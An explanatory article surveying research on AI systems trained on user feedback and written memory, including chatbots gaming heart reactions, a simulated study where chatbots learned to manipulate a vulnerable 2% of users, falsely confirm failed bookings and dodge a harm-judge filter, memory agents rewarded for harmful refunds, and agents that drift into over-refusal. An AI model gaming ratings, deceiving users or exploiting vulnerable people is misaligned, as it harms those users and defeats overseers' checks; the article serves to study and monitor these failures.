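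The model exploited its feedback by saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only at that weight, but even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

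Users did give more hearts, as the predictor had forecast. By contrast, the high predicted scores of version 12 of Meta's character model did not carry over to real users. An A/B test that counted only hearts would have favored the version with the most gaming. The separate helpfulness score and people reading the replies revealed the problem.

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. If the two scores are simply added, a heart can make up for an unhelpful reply. With their condition, a mid-conversation goodbye would earn nothing if the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

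### How little unfiltered conversations teach

Written feedback contains more information than a heart reaction, but much of it is unreliable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users retried a request with feedback, such as a complaint or clarification, while in only 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction.

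In one of their methods, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote its reply using the user's feedback. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Without filtering, this raised its scores by only 2.5 points on tests based on real users' conversations and 3.3 points on standard tests. When reward models filtered out poor prompts and rewrites that were worse than the originals, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points.

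The filter provided much of the information about reply quality that the raw conversations lacked. In a comparison that left out the users' feedback, the model rewrote its reply from scratch, which raised its overall win rate on the user-based test from 32.5% to 46.3%. Including the feedback raised it to 52.0%, so the users' comments accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

The data may have understated the value of users' complaints. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so the complaints were often about replies the trained model had never given. The experiment also used a fixed dataset, whereas Jin and colleagues expect major gains from training in a live loop. The model's own behaviour would then affect which complaints it received.

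### What BlenderBot's users rewarded

Meta ran into many of these problems earlier with BlenderBot 3, the chatbot it put online in August 2022. Its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), promised continual learning but explained in a footnote that this meant training in successive large batches. Meta later released conversations from the site, and two studies in 2023 tested what a chatbot could learn from them.

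In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used signals that people gave without pressing a button. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict which replies would produce it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. The chatbot's weights stayed the same. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons won by the new reply minus the percentage won by the original model's reply.

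| What the classifier looked for in the user's next message | Net preference | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no classifier | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any message at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words, positive in tone | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting for any further message produced the highest share of controversial replies, possibly because provocation makes people answer. Selecting for long messages gave the largest gain in preference but also made more replies unfriendly. Selecting for joy improved on the original model in all three columns. Each figure is based on about 200 replies, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the halving of controversial replies.

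Using joy as a target is still risky. Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy can also mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's misfortune. A reply chosen to make someone happy may also be flattering. The share of insincere replies was 22.5% with the joy signal and 20% without it, too small a difference to show whether the signal encourages flattery.

### Hostile ratings and sincere ones

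BlenderBot's public site also attracted people who wanted to make the chatbot misbehave. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. These participants still often gave genuine ratings. Ordinary disagreement was a larger problem. Of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical, crowdworkers considered 53% good.

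To remove unreliable raters, Xu and colleagues trained a model on part of the ratings and used it to predict the rest. They dropped a user's ratings if too many contradicted the predictions. This raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, while training on crowdworkers' judgements instead gave 88.8%. Using the raw ratings directly did not significantly improve the chatbot. The final version, BlenderBot 3x, learned from replies scored by a reward model that combined users' ratings, crowdworkers' judgements and safety data. People judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

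Meta's later work on hearts handled hostile users differently. Han and colleagues found that users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. Filtering out adversarial examples with a safety classifier barely reduced this bias, so the team kept them and relied on the separate safety reward. The slight rise in safety violations suggests that this reward did not fully offset the effect of the hearts.

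Neither approach would remove the ratings that favour flattery. Users who sincerely enjoy compliments are not attackers, and if most users enjoy them, a filter based on agreement will keep their ratings and may discard those of the few who object.

### Why replay and distance limits miss flattery

OpenAI has not said whether it used replay or a distance limit in the April update. Replaying old conversations with their thumbs ratings would have repeated the same preference for agreeable replies. Replaying examples in which the model politely contradicts a user would help, but only because someone had already judged those replies correct, which the ratings don't show.

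A distance limit doesn't judge a change either. In Meta's most heart-seeking version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Counting only whether a reply contains the word, that is a divergence of

0.028 × ln(0.028/0.0072) + 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.9928) ≈ 0.017 nats

The KL penalty would be just as large if the model had begun to recommend a doctor in those replies, when users needed one. Anchoring the April update tightly to GG would have preserved the flattery GG already had. A looser limit with a moving anchor could have let small changes add up, as in the earlier thirty-round example.

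Training can treat flattery as an error only if some part of the reward penalizes it, as OpenAI's sycophancy score did for GPT-5. The developer must then decide where encouragement ends and flattery begins, and test that decision on conversations that differ from those used in training. Testing that only averaged results over typical users could still miss an agent that behaved well with most people and manipulated only susceptible ones.

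## Simulated users and an agent that learns whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Some learned to manipulate a small minority of users while treating everyone else properly. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights that had already been through safety training. The team repeated the main tests on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

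### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The team built four settings in which a bad reply might earn a good rating:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drug use, and asks what the chatbot thinks.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error.
- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. Another model estimates how likely the user is to do it, and users who go ahead report a good experience.
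- In political-questions, the wording of a question reveals the user's political views.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, 3,200 for each combination of topic and type of user. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from the user's point of view, on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies in action-advice, where Llama's ratings were not realistic enough. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model assigned to each. For example, if the model assigned a probability of 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 6, the reward was 7.2.

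In each deployment round, the current chatbot held thousands of conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth by reward as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then updated the chatbot with KTO, the method that broke down for one version of the tangram player. They repeated these rounds until the average rating stopped rising. They usually used 160 new situations per combination in each round and never reused a situation, which limited a run to 20 rounds.

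Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to take heroin, and it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit how to take medicine from her pharmacy unnoticed. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The action-advice chatbot left out the risks, which made users much more likely to take the harmful action. All the Gemma models showed the same pattern. A simpler method than KTO, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour but more slowly and less reliably, so KTO was not the cause.

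### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In those runs, a harmful reply could win over any user. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged them. The chatbot could read notes from earlier conversations, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

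Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with the rest. In one pair of tests, a chef called Mateo wrote that he had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when notes about him described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and should fear him.

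Vulnerable users received harmful replies about as often when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain this, although KTO uses a different objective. The formula treats each input separately, so the number of users who send a given input does not affect the best reply to it. Suppose the chatbot initially endorses a harmful plan in 1% of replies. With vulnerable users, endorsing the plan earns 0.5 more reward than discouraging it, and with other users it earns 0.5 less. With β = 0.1, the best policy endorses the plan in 60% of replies to vulnerable users and 0.007% of replies to everyone else.

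A small group still has to provide enough examples for the agent to learn from. In a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong, the team argues that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. If a commercial chatbot received a million ratings in a round, 2% would be 20,000 examples.

An average over all users can hide this kind of change. Suppose that 1% of conversations were harmful before an update, and that the update makes half of the conversations with 2% of users harmful while the rate for other users stays the same. The overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.98%. A tester would need about 1,200 conversations with each version for that difference to equal two standard errors, but would almost certainly see the change in 20 conversations with vulnerable users. In the example with β = 0.1, the overall rate would rise even less, from 1% to 1.2%, because the replies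 to other users became safer.

### How the chatbot recognised them

The notes made vulnerable users easy to spot, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users vulnerable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to manipulate users who liked red faster than it had learned to manipulate users described as gullible. The team suggests that a safety-trained model may start out more careful with someone described as gullible.

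Removing the notes did not prevent targeting. When the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so after two. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the other group.

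These tests make the result more general, but they don't show that targeting a 2% minority works with weak cues. The chatbot loses reward when it targets the wrong user, and a rare group is harder to identify. Suppose a cue appears in messages from 80% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, they make up only about 25% of those who show the cue. With the rewards above, endorsing a harmful plan would lose an average of 0.25 points in that group, so training would discourage it. Among users who show two independent cues of this kind, 84% are vulnerable, and endorsing the plan would gain an average of 0.34 points. Giving a chatbot more memory of its users can therefore create an incentive to manipulate them.

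### Mixing in safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to every round of training. The examples came from two public datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and PKU-SafeRLHF. This approach, which resembles experience replay, reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

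A likely reason is that the safety examples and the therapy conversations look different. A model can refuse dangerous requests that resemble the safety data and still encourage a therapy user who wants approval. Replay protects behaviour best on inputs like the stored ones, so a developer would need examples of good replies to vulnerable users in therapy conversations.

The safety data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report scores on two tests of flattery and one of toxicity. Lower scores are better on all three. The first test measures how much the model's answers to quiz questions change when the user states an opinion. The second measures how much its comments on a piece of work depend on the user's attitude to it. The third measures the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence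 is toxic.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Flattery in answers | Flattery in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

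On these tests, the version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. The version with safety data looked much safer, although it still encouraged harmful plans in therapy. A developer who relied on the tests for a release check would have approved both versions. The tests did detect some of the change when all therapy users were vulnerable, and in political-questions, where flattery was the main problem.

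Adding notes about the user exposed the targeting. A version trained with 10% vulnerable users advised a user with no notes against methamphetamine, but recommended the drug when two lines of notes described the user as dependent and trusting.

### Filtering with a judge

The second safeguard was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and removed those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried adding the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and it failed in two ways.

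In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. The team thinks the chatbot extrapolated from the mild examples that remained. Suppose replies range from 0, firm discouragement, to 10, practical help with a theft, and the judge removes everything above 4. If vulnerable users prefer a 4 to a 2, the chatbot still learns from the remaining examples that more encouragement is better. Once it starts producing 8s, the judge discards them, so the chatbot is never penalized for them. Cursor dealt with broken tool calls by keeping the rejected examples as negative ones, but that did not reliably work here.

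In the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks, the judge missed much of the harm. For bookings, it had access to the record of the failure, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. It filtered out the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the ticket search had failed.

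The change follows from how users rate each response. If users give 3 out of 10 for an admitted error, 6 for a plausible excuse not to book and 8 for a false confirmation, the excuse becomes the best-rated option once the filter removes false confirmations. The excuse is also harder to detect, because a user who receives a false confirmation will eventually discover that there is no booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place.

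### Objections to the simulation

The most obvious objection is that no real people rated the replies. Williams and colleagues respond that repeated deployment with real users would be expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They also argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which people may do because they want validation, judge a reply before its consequences appear, or cannot see what the chatbot did. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model better at misleading real evaluators about factual and coding questions. This supports the general mechanism, but those evaluators were not a vulnerable minority whom the model had learned to recognise.

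A second objection is that the researchers built the users' vulnerability into the simulation. For example, they told the rating model that a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The chatbot still had to learn how to exploit such preferences and which users to target. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rate only some. The researchers accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, and they do not claim to know how often it happens in practice. That is a fair reply, but the practical risk remains unmeasured.

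Commercial developers also combine user ratings with other rewards. If endorsing a harmful plan gains 0.5 points from a vulnerable user's rating but loses 0.6 from a safety score, it lowers the total reward. This could work well against open encouragement of drug use, which a judge can recognise, but would do less against the excuse about subtitles, which GPT-4o-mini often missed. The balance between rewards can also shift, as it did in the April 2025 OpenAI update described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators and AI judges make exploitable mistakes too, but concede that the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and so cannot target that person's weaknesses.

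### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a direct replication with real users or with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the 2% result remains a finding about small models from 2024 in a simulation. Newer studies test parts of it.

A newer model can learn to harm only some users, though in this case it learned from stories rather than from anyone's approval. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, on collections containing stories of sabotage. With 100 such stories, the model gave harmful advice to rude users 18.6% of the time, and with 2,000 it did so 59.9% of the time. The rate for polite users stayed low.

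*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) bears on the objection about built-in vulnerability. It argues that a model can gradually become misaligned even when its training appears harmless. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on feedback from simulated users who praise clear or practical explanations and accept refusals. These users do not ask for harmful validation, so the experiment complements therapy-talk. It concerns misalignment in general, though, and does not test whether a model singles out a minority of users.

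Many newer tests still simulate the user. *CogManip* (2026) examines manipulation by 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o both plays the user and judges the conversations. Such tests can compare models cheaply, but they cannot show how real vulnerable people would respond.

### Monitoring by user group

A developer who trains on user ratings needs to measure harm separately for different groups of users. The simplest approach is to send the same request with different notes about the user, as in Mateo's case, and compare the replies. The developer can repeat this for every new version and for the original model to detect slow drift too. The team wrote on LessWrong that running such tests on every user's stored notes would need few enough resources to do periodically, but would probably miss some harmful behaviour.

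The favourite-colour test shows why a fixed list of vulnerable groups is not enough. The developer could also swap notes between randomly chosen users and look for the details that change the replies most. Many of those changes will be harmless, and some will be due to chance. If a developer checks 50 groups and flags any with a harm rate at least two standard errors above normal, about one will be flagged by chance each round. A second sample from the same group can show whether the difference is real.

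The judge must also see what the user wrote. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), researchers took replies in which open models pushed a user and paired each with a second user message, identical to the original except for the sentence in which the user disclosed something personal. AI judges then labelled the new pairs. About 88% of the resulting examples belonged to replies whose label changed, so the reply alone was often not enough to tell whether it exploited a vulnerability. However, the judges found only 14.3% of the swapped pairs natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals.

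Finally, the measure of harm has to be independent of the user's rating. The developer of a booking assistant can compare each reply with the booking tool's record, which exposes a false confirmation even if the user is pleased. The record would also identify every conversation with an error, and a person could then check whether the chatbot mentioned it. Reading the model's written reasoning is less reliable. After training, the therapy chatbot's reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were, according to the notes, certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the chatbot reasoned its way to advising against it in only one of 20 responses.

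Advice about health or money has no such record, so someone has to find out what people believed and did afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour separately from how often the models used manipulative tactics, and some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. The study did not train models on the participants' feedback. A developer could use the same measurements to compare successive versions of a deployed agent, with enough participants from each group to detect harm that falls on only a few.

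## Agents that learn through written memory while their weights stay fixed

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could read notes about each user, but they learned through changes to their weights. Other agents learn only through notes. After a task, the agent writes down what it learned, and later it looks up the notes that seem relevant and reads them along with the new request. Its weights stay fixed, so learning cannot overwrite anything in them, but the agent can still lose skills and drift.

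### How a note changes behaviour

In symbols, the arrangement described by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, is

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the request, M is the store of notes, and M(x) is the few notes the agent retrieves for x. The policy π stays the same while M changes. The store can hold complete records of past attempts, short lessons drawn from them, or facts about a user. To find relevant notes, many systems convert the request and each note into a list of numbers, then pick the notes whose lists are closest to the request's.

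A single note in memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Suppose a customer-service agent offers a refund in 10% of complaints, and a note that refunds earn good ratings raises this to 90%. The KL divergence between its behaviour with and without the note is about 1.76 nats. Limits on weight training can't prevent this shift, because it happens without any training.

The refund example comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested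 deep breathing. The agents gamed feedback without any change to their weights, a problem that *ANCHOR* (2026) also describes. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, so the results show how models use a misleading history but not how often one arises.

### Solved tasks that fail again

Correct feedback can make written memory very useful. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, their own company's memory system, on 97 banking tasks with a simulated customer. The agent attempted each task four times and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. The benchmark's evaluator, rather than a person, provided the feedback by checking the bank's database after each conversation.

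The study compared two kinds of memory. In the first, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. It saved successful actions as "verified rules", but after a failure it could save only a warning, because it didn't know the correct actions. In the second, it was also given the correct actions after each failure and wrote a rule from them. The last column below shows how often a success on one attempt was followed by a success on the next.

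| Model | Feedback stored | Success rate (%) | Tasks solved at least once | Success repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4 | 13 | 61 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3 | 16 | 88 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0 | 32 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8 | 40 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7 | 62 | 83 |

Corrections brought the largest gains, but many of Mistral's new successes did not last. In the results for individual tasks, it failed on the next attempt after 15 of 43 successes with corrections, compared with 3 of 26 when it learned from verdicts alone. Corrections let it solve harder tasks, which it may be more likely to fail on later attempts. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral solved at least once without memory, it solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues consider these losses small enough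 to be due to chance. This is plausible, but they ran each version only once.

The lessons seem to have helped mainly with the task that produced them. By the end of the first pass, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agent did about as well on its first attempt at a task as it did without memory. The experiment therefore shows that the agent learned from recurring situations, not that it transferred lessons between types of task.

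The evaluator's verdicts were also always correct. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a verified rule, except to combine two rules for similar situations. This protects good rules as long as the verdicts are reliable. If a customer's thumbs-up counted as verification, the agent could learn a rule to grant unjustified refunds, and later evidence could not weaken it.

### When a user's preferences change

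A memory of personal preferences, by contrast, has to change when people change their minds. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) gave an agent separate notes for each simulated user. If a request was ambiguous and the notes didn't clarify it, the agent could ask one question before acting. If it then chose wrongly, the user corrected it.

A language model turned each useful answer or correction into a short note, then looked for a similar existing note about the same user. If it found one, it rewrote that note; otherwise, it added the new one. For example, if a user who had preferred Coke said they now preferred Sprite, the model could rewrite the note about Coke.

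The tests covered 40 users of a household robot and 20 online shoppers. The agent first learned their preferences and handled new requests using only its notes. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent went through a second round of learning and testing. The table gives success rates in percent, which can be compared fairly only within each column because the preferences differ between the two tests.

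| Feedback the agent could use | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Answers to its questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tests, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory, because its outdated notes made requests look clear and it stopped asking. Corrections fixed this problem, and letting the agent ask questions as well made little further difference after the change.

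Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs corrections when preferences change unannounced. Suppose a user's preference between two options switches once, at a random point in 1,000 requests that otherwise look the same. An agent that never learns from corrections makes at least 250 mistakes on average, while one that knows the first preference and learns from its first mistake after the switch makes at most one.

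The proof assumes that every correction is right, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. A single confused reply can change these notes, whereas COPR's stored targets would resist change even when a person's preferences had really shifted.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Notes can also deteriorate when nobody's preferences have changed and all the feedback is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep condensing past attempts into general lessons. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 out of 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its lessons after each. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%.

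The researchers had chosen those puzzles because the model could solve them, so some of the drop could be because its earlier successes were lucky. Ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles give a better estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the solutions and 38.5% after ten. In the experiment with 19 puzzles, condensing all the solutions together did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

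The lessons became distorted, for example by merging different kinds of puzzle or losing the conditions under which a rule applied. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because no new task had displaced an old one. The result for a user is much the same, since the agent now fails at a task it used to complete.

More capable models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain. Keeping the original records helped, as agents that could choose when to condense them were about twice as accurate as agents that had to do so every round. As with experience replay, the old evidence remained available, but a store of complete records keeps growing.

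### Repeated changes to the code around the model

An agent also has a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) examined whether successive changes to the harness build on one another. The agent used GPT-5.5 with fixed weights. Three automated methods improved its harness on 12 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then ran a second round with ten more tasks added.

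GEPA changed only the prompt, and Meta Harness changed the code. Both checked whether a change had damaged earlier tasks only after accepting it, if at all. RELAI-VCL, from the researchers' own company, could change any part of the harness, and during the search it rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
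|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only when the check was part of the update, but 22 tasks with two attempts each are weak evidence for this. RELAI-VCL's gain in the second round was two attempts out of 44, and GEPA succeeded in only one fewer attempt than the original agent after the first round. On the ten new tasks alone, the figures imply that Meta Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts after round 1 and RELAI-VCL in 13. The methods also changed different parts of the harness, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the check. Running RELAI-VCL with and without the check would be a better test.

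GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, with the added text organised as lessons about particular tasks. The study stopped after two rounds, so it didn't test whether these lessons still help on a third set of tasks. Two rounds are also too few to detect the slow decline that Cursor's regression tests could miss.

### Safety declines even when the lessons look harmless

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that learned from their own task experience rather than from human ratings. The agents practised only on harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated home, and read up to three notes with each new task. The main measure was the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that an agent carries out, as judged by GPT-4o.

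The researchers tested safety every 20 steps in the home and every 10 steps on the web. In the home, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high. None of the seven models returned to its starting level in either setting. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models. In the "longer prompt" columns, extra instructions of about the same length replaced the notes.

| Model | Web: before | Web: with notes | Web: longer prompt | Home: before | Home: with notes | Home: longer prompt |
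|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

The longer prompt returned the rates to near their starting values, so the content of the notes caused most of the change. The notes were mostly about how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. In one case, an agent with notes about activating and moving objects agreed to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, although each note was harmless by itself.

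Zhao and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its attack success rate on 657 web tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. If the two measurements were independent, that difference would be little more than one standard error. The rate stayed high in later measurements, but this is weaker evidence than the early rise across seven models.

Shao and colleagues found a much larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests, but only 54.4% after three rounds of learning strategies from ordinary programming tasks.

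When Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memory, records of refusals limited the rise in attack success. But the agents also succeeded less often on harmless tasks, because they began to refuse too much. The researchers plot this drop without stating figures, so it is hard to judge whether it would be acceptable in a product.

### Inspecting, deleting, restoring and sharing lessons

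Notes are far easier to inspect than weights, but reading them may not show how they affect the agent's behaviour. In the household tests, for example, some of the notes simply advised the agent to locate an object before using it. A developer therefore also needs to compare how the agent behaves with and without its notes.

Deleting one bad lesson is also easier with written memory. In a trained model, the influence of one rating is mixed with that of thousands of others, and the cleanest way to remove it is to retrain without it. A developer can delete a note directly, but copies of its lesson may survive, because systems such as Spark merge similar notes and derive new ones from groups of old ones. Records of the agent's behaviour can also support the deleted lesson. If a note about refunds led to 30 refunds that customers rated highly, deleting the note would leave 30 favourable records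 from which the agent could relearn the lesson. To prevent this, the developer would need to know which notes and conversations each lesson came from. None of these studies deleted a known bad lesson and measured whether behaviour recovered.

The developer can roll the agent back fully by emptying the store, which leaves the original model. Restoring an earlier copy of the store keeps the older lessons but loses any good ones added since, just as restoring old weights does. The developer needs to save these copies in advance, especially if the system rewrites notes in place, as Liang and colleagues' agent does.

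A lesson can affect every user who shares the memory store. Liang and colleagues keep each user's notes separate, so a mistaken note affects only one person, but every new user has to teach the agent from the beginning. Private notes can also help an agent exploit one person's weaknesses, as in the therapy simulation.

Spark shares its notes across users and models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read the notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% when it wrote its own. A bad lesson could presumably spread the same way. A shared note can affect another user's next request, while an update to shared weights reaches everyone only after training and, ideally, a release check.

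### Conservative rules for notes

The nearest equivalent of a fixed anchor is a set of instructions that no note may override. In the banking experiment, the bank's policy documents took priority over memory whenever the two conflicted. Such a rule should block a lesson to refund every complaint if that lesson contradicts the policy. But Tablan and colleagues did not test the agent without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. The rule would also do little about the household notes, because advice on locating objects does not contradict any safety policy.

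Another rule delays learning until the outcome is known. Spark saves notes only after a conversation has ended and the feedback has arrived, which keeps an agent from saving a mistake it is confident about midway through. This works less well if the feedback is wrong or if harm appears only weeks later.

Human approval of new entries is an obvious safeguard, but none of the four 2026 studies of banking, personal preferences, harness changes and safety tested it. In the banking experiment, no person reviewed the notes. A reviewer would probably catch a rule to skip identity checks, but would have little reason to reject the household notes. At one minute per note, reviewing 1,000 new notes a day would also take almost 17 hours. A developer could require approval only for notes that authorise payments, relax a check or apply to all users.

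The other notes still need testing as a group, because notes that are harmless individually can do damage together. Before deploying a new version of the store, the developer could run the agent on old tasks, on harmful requests, and, to detect excessive refusals, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Comparing the results with those from the previous store would show what the latest notes changed. An empty store would serve as a fixed baseline that the developer can return to at any time, as long as the model stays the same.
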